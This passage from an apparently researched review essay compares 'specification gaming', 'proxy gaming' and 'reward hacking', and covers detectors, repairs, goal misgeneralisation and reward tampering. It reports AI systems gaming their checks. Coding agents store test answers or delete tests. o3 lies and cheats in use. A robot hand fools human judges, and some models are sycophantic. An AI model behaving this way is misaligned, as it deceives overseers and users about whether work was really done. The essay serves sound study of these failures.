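| Hovering hand | A person's choice between clips | Grasping the ball | Nothing written | Yes | Inspecting the behaviour, which the judges had misread | Causal |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Several reward signals, including users' ratings | Helpful answers | Nothing written | Yes | Early use after release | Regressional or extremal |
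| Compiler with stored answers | Visible tests | A working compiler | Tests yes, request no | Partly | Hidden tests and reading the code | Extremal |
| Social media feed | Predicted reactions | Posts that people value | Yes | Yes | Surveying users | Regressional, then causal |
| Hospital programme | Predicted cost | Finding the sickest patients | Yes | Yes | Comparing scores with health records | None needed |
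| Ambulances | 75 per cent of urgent calls reached in eight minutes | Survival | Sometimes | Yes | Spikes in the records, inspectors, whistle-blowers | Adversarial |
| Volkswagen | A laboratory emissions test and a ban on defeat devices | Clean driving | Test yes, ban no | Yes | Road tests | Adversarial |

Deciding which mechanism fits each case is a matter of judgement. The compiler case would count as adversarial if the model had aims of its own. The hospital programme needs no mechanism to explain it, because cost did not match illness even before anyone used cost to select patients.

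If the two terms named two distinct kinds of failure, objectives that their designers took at face value would fail visibly, and known stand-ins would fail in ways that only a separate check could reveal. Most rows of the table fit this pattern. Anyone who watched the falling creatures or the flipped brick could see the problem, while it took road tests, surveys and health records to expose the emissions software, the feed and the hospital scores. The boat is the clear exception, because its objective was a known stand-in and it still failed visibly.

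### The argument for one term

People write objectives to get something else. Those who reward a boat for points, for example, hope the points will lead to what they want. Every specification is therefore a proxy for what its author intends, and authors differ only in how aware they are of the gap between the two. On this view, people call proxy gaming "specification gaming" when they had forgotten they were using a proxy.

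The formal work needs only one pair of ideas, a proxy reward and a true reward. Skalse and colleagues apply it to the boat, the evolved radio, and universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses the same pair whatever the source of the reward. Osei adopted it for the cleaning robot, although hiding dirt under a rug is plainly a loophole. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) goes further and treats the whole problem as a property of the evaluator, the component that assigns the scores. On this view, two systems with the same evaluator differ only in how hard they search against it. None of these definitions depends on what the objective's designer intended.

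Attempts to detect the two separately support the same conclusion. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, list specification gaming and "proxy optimization" as different categories, with the circling boat as an example of the first and the pursuit of clicks over user satisfaction as an example of the second. Their detector for specification gaming measures how far the ratio of proxy reward to true reward has moved from its usual value, and their detector for proxy optimisation looks for a large drop in the correlation between the two rewards.

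Suppose the usual ratio of proxy to true reward is 1, and an agent receives true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four parts of an episode. If the proxy rewards are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the ratio rises tenfold but the correlation stays perfect. Only the specification-gaming detector reacts, even though the change of scale is harmless. If the proxy rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, both totals are 10 and the overall ratio looks normal, but the correlation falls from 1 to −1. Only the proxy-optimisation detector reacts. The detectors use different calculations, but neither tests whether the author meant the objective to define success. Both also need the true reward, which a designer outside a simulator rarely has.

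### The argument for two terms

The distinction is more useful to someone who has to find and fix a failure. They can spot a loophole by examining the system's behaviour, but a drifting proxy is harder to spot because the behaviour it produces looks reasonable at every step.

Gabor and colleagues compared the two kinds of check directly. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, hid 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and had language models judge the finished programs. Only 12 of the 308 attempts by Codex and Claude Code involved gaming, so the figures are rough, but on the 145 problems with sound tests the two best judges caught every case and raised no false alarms. Hidden tests were less reliable. On the same problems, six of Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and two of those six were honest attempts. Three other programs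 took a shortcut and passed every test.

Reading a system's output works much less well for detecting gaming when the objective is approval, because the output can mislead evaluators, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study. Reading a patient's score would not have exposed the fault in the hospital programme either.

The repairs differ too, as the next table shows.

| What went wrong | Repair that fits | Repair that would not help |
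|---|---|---|
| The rule lacked a condition (Lego brick, empty list) | Add the condition | Training for less time, since the exploit was easier than the task |
| The simulator had a bug (creatures propelled by numerical errors) | Fix the simulator | A better reward, which leaves the bug in place |
| The agent could collect a bonus repeatedly (simulated bicycle) | Use a potential-based bonus | A larger fixed prize for finishing, if the agent can delay |
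| The measure tracked the goal only up to a point (reward models, average speed) | Check the goal separately, stop early or collect new data | Banning one known symptom, such as long answers |
| The measure disagreed with the goal from the start (hospital costs) | Choose another measure | Stopping early, or predicting the same measure better |
| People had reasons to cheat (ambulances, emissions) | Audit the data, test in normal conditions, weaken the incentive | A stricter rule that nobody can check |

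The table's six rows suggest that two terms are too few. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, and instead distinguish cases where the reward was flawed from cases where the environment left a loophole. The first kind calls for a new reward, and the second for a bug fix or an explicit constraint. They admit that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because reward and environment specify the task together.

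### The boat, the hand and the tests

Dharna and colleagues ask whether the boat would have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places, or if the track had had no lagoon, and answer "Likely not." The fault therefore lay in the score and the track together, and a designer could have changed either. Calling the behaviour specification gaming correctly suggests that a few seconds of video would expose it, and calling it proxy gaming correctly suggests that the score was a poor guide to racing. Both points hold whichever label is used, so the label adds nothing to them.

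The game NetHack has the same problem as the boat race, but the failure is harder to see. Players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface, which happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing. Designers therefore use the game's score as the reward. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Killing monsters is normal play, so a short clip would look fine, but a record of how deep the agents went would show the failure.

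The question about wording has no answer for the hovering hand, because a person's preference between two clips has no wording. The question about how the failure shows is no easier to answer, because the judges watched the behaviour and were still fooled. A second camera would have exposed the trick, but that camera would be a simple held-out measure. Watching and measuring therefore differ in degree, and the useful question is whether the evidence already used for scoring would reveal the failure. The boat's video would reveal it, but the clips of the hand did not.

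The compiler with stored answers met one of its two specifications, the tests, but not the other, the user's request. Many programs fall between such cases and genuine solutions. Gabor and colleagues describe programs that search all the possibilities for small inputs and return a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. They count these "heuristic solutions" as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because they might be the agent's best effort. On the sound problems, 20.7 per cent of Claude Code's programs were heuristic solutions and 2.1 per cent stored test answers. A study that counted only stored answers would therefore report a much lower rate than one that counted both.

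These cases support merging the two terms in theory, because a single gap between score and goal describes all three failures and the mathematics doesn't require a second. The two questions behind the distinction are still worth asking, since one suggests where to look and the other what to change. But their answers often point to different labels for the same case, so the terms work poorly as categories that each case must fall into.

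### Repairs that change the failure

Fixing one kind of failure can also introduce the other. After the boat case, OpenAI suggested demonstrations and human feedback. It also suggested training on many similar games, so that the program could infer a common-sense reward for a new one, but warned in the same post that a neural network might then assign high reward to situations that no person would want. Learning the reward would remove the list of points that the program could exploit, but the learned reward would have its own errors.

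The hovering hand appeared the following year, in OpenAI's work on human feedback. DeepMind's team had written a test for stacking the brick, but OpenAI relied on human judges to assess grasping, so the weakness was in what the judges could see rather than in a written rule. Developers who replace a judge's general impression with a list of criteria return to written rules. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this, and their model apparently found shortcuts through the list.

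Repairs of the same kind can also fail. Dharna and colleagues report an experiment with the war game StarCraft II in which the reward counted damage to the enemy's health and shields. Some enemy units have shields that recover, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. Once the researchers had removed this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator. After enough patches, a designer has reason to suspect that the reward is a poor proxy for winning and that more patches will be needed.

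### Training or use

Another dispute concerns when the behaviour happens. In *steve2152's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to people calling it "reward hacking" when OpenAI's o3 lied and cheated in ordinary use. He defines reward hacking, or specification gaming, as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning by a strategy that whoever set up the reward did not want. A model in use normally receives no reward, so its cheating would not usually fit this definition. Training might have rewarded cheating, in which case the hacking happened earlier. But even training that made cheating impossible might have produced a model so intent on results that it cheated later.

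Rauno Arike, replying to Byrnes, proposed that "reward hacking" apply only to training, and that "specification gaming" cover any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, including an objective that a user types into a prompt. Byrnes objected that if a customer writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and o3 deletes the tests, the model has disobeyed the specification and so can hardly have gamed it. Arike agreed that deleting tests when asked to debug code is a failure to follow instructions, but said it would be gaming if the customer had asked the model to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass. If that request also included "Don't cheat", Arike thought the answer would depend on what the phrase implies.

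Another commenter, Kei, pointed out that many people already use both terms for unwanted behaviour that scores well on an evaluation, whether or not anyone trains on the result. The broad use has a practical advantage, because under the narrow one the same behaviour on the same tests would have different names if one company trained on the scores and another only published them.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner define gaming broadly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it "scores highly as per an evaluation function". The behaviour does not have to satisfy the wording of a specification, so the definition also covers proxy gaming. Under this definition, deleting the tests in Byrnes's example counts as gaming if something then scores the result by whether the tests pass,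 but not if an annoyed customer is the only judge.

The two sides also differ over sycophancy. The 2026 paper calls it a well-documented form of specification gaming in use. Byrnes says it is reward hacking only if the average user dislikes it, and guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of it. Whether it counts depends on whether it is judged by the user's immediate taste or by the developer's aim of giving good answers.

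*Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores too highly, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. The essay argues that the difference affects which fixes work. Sycophancy can come from a faulty reward without any cheating on a task, while a model trained on documents about reward hacking can game tasks even if no reward was faulty. More secure training tasks will not prevent task gaming of this kind, and the essay suggests making models less anxious to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction, using "reward hacking" for training and saying that models "cheat" on evaluations.

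The broad meaning of "reward hacking" is more convenient for most users, because they see a model's behaviour and not its training. But the term sounds like an explanation, so someone who uses it for a model that deletes tests may assume that training rewarded deleting them. People outside the company usually don't know whether it did.

### Three neighbouring failures

Gaming requires a flawed objective, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. The definition also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal there.

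The standard experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

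*CoinRun* (2023) reports figures from a similar experiment. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from gaming in that the reward function does not reward the behaviour. In CoastRunners, the circling boat earned more reward than a racing one, whereas the CoinRun agent earned nothing for reaching an empty wall. The repair also differs. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour without changing the reward, by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. Byrnes matches specification gaming with "outer" misalignment, where the reward does not match what people want, and goal misgeneralisation with "inner" misalignment, where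 what the system has learned to value differs from the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur in one system.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the evidence for specification gaming strong and the evidence for goal misgeneralisation much weaker. All the review's examples of goal misgeneralisation came from demonstrations. Nobody could show which goal, if any, a system had learned, because observers see only its behaviour.

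Plain inability is easier to distinguish from gaming in principle, because a system that cannot do a task usually scores badly, and successful gaming earns a good score. Most failures in Gabor and colleagues' experiment came from inability. On the sound problems, between 21 and 37 per cent of each agent's programs were genuine attempts that failed, and at most 2.1 per cent stored test answers. Scores cannot distinguish the two when the tests are too weak to catch mistakes. Hadshar mentions a similar doubt about whether language models that state falsehoods are gaming the training objective or simply lack the correct information.

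A system's own account can help distinguish the cases. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reports that models which cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked, so misunderstanding the request does not explain their behaviour. Another difference is that better training reduces inability but may not reduce goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if a system plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, better planning will make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

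Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define that process to include the program that calculates the reward, the information it receives and any means people use to update it. They exclude cases in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the process.

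Other writers classify tampering differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects it could detect. Such detection is hard because tampering can alter the information the reward function receives.
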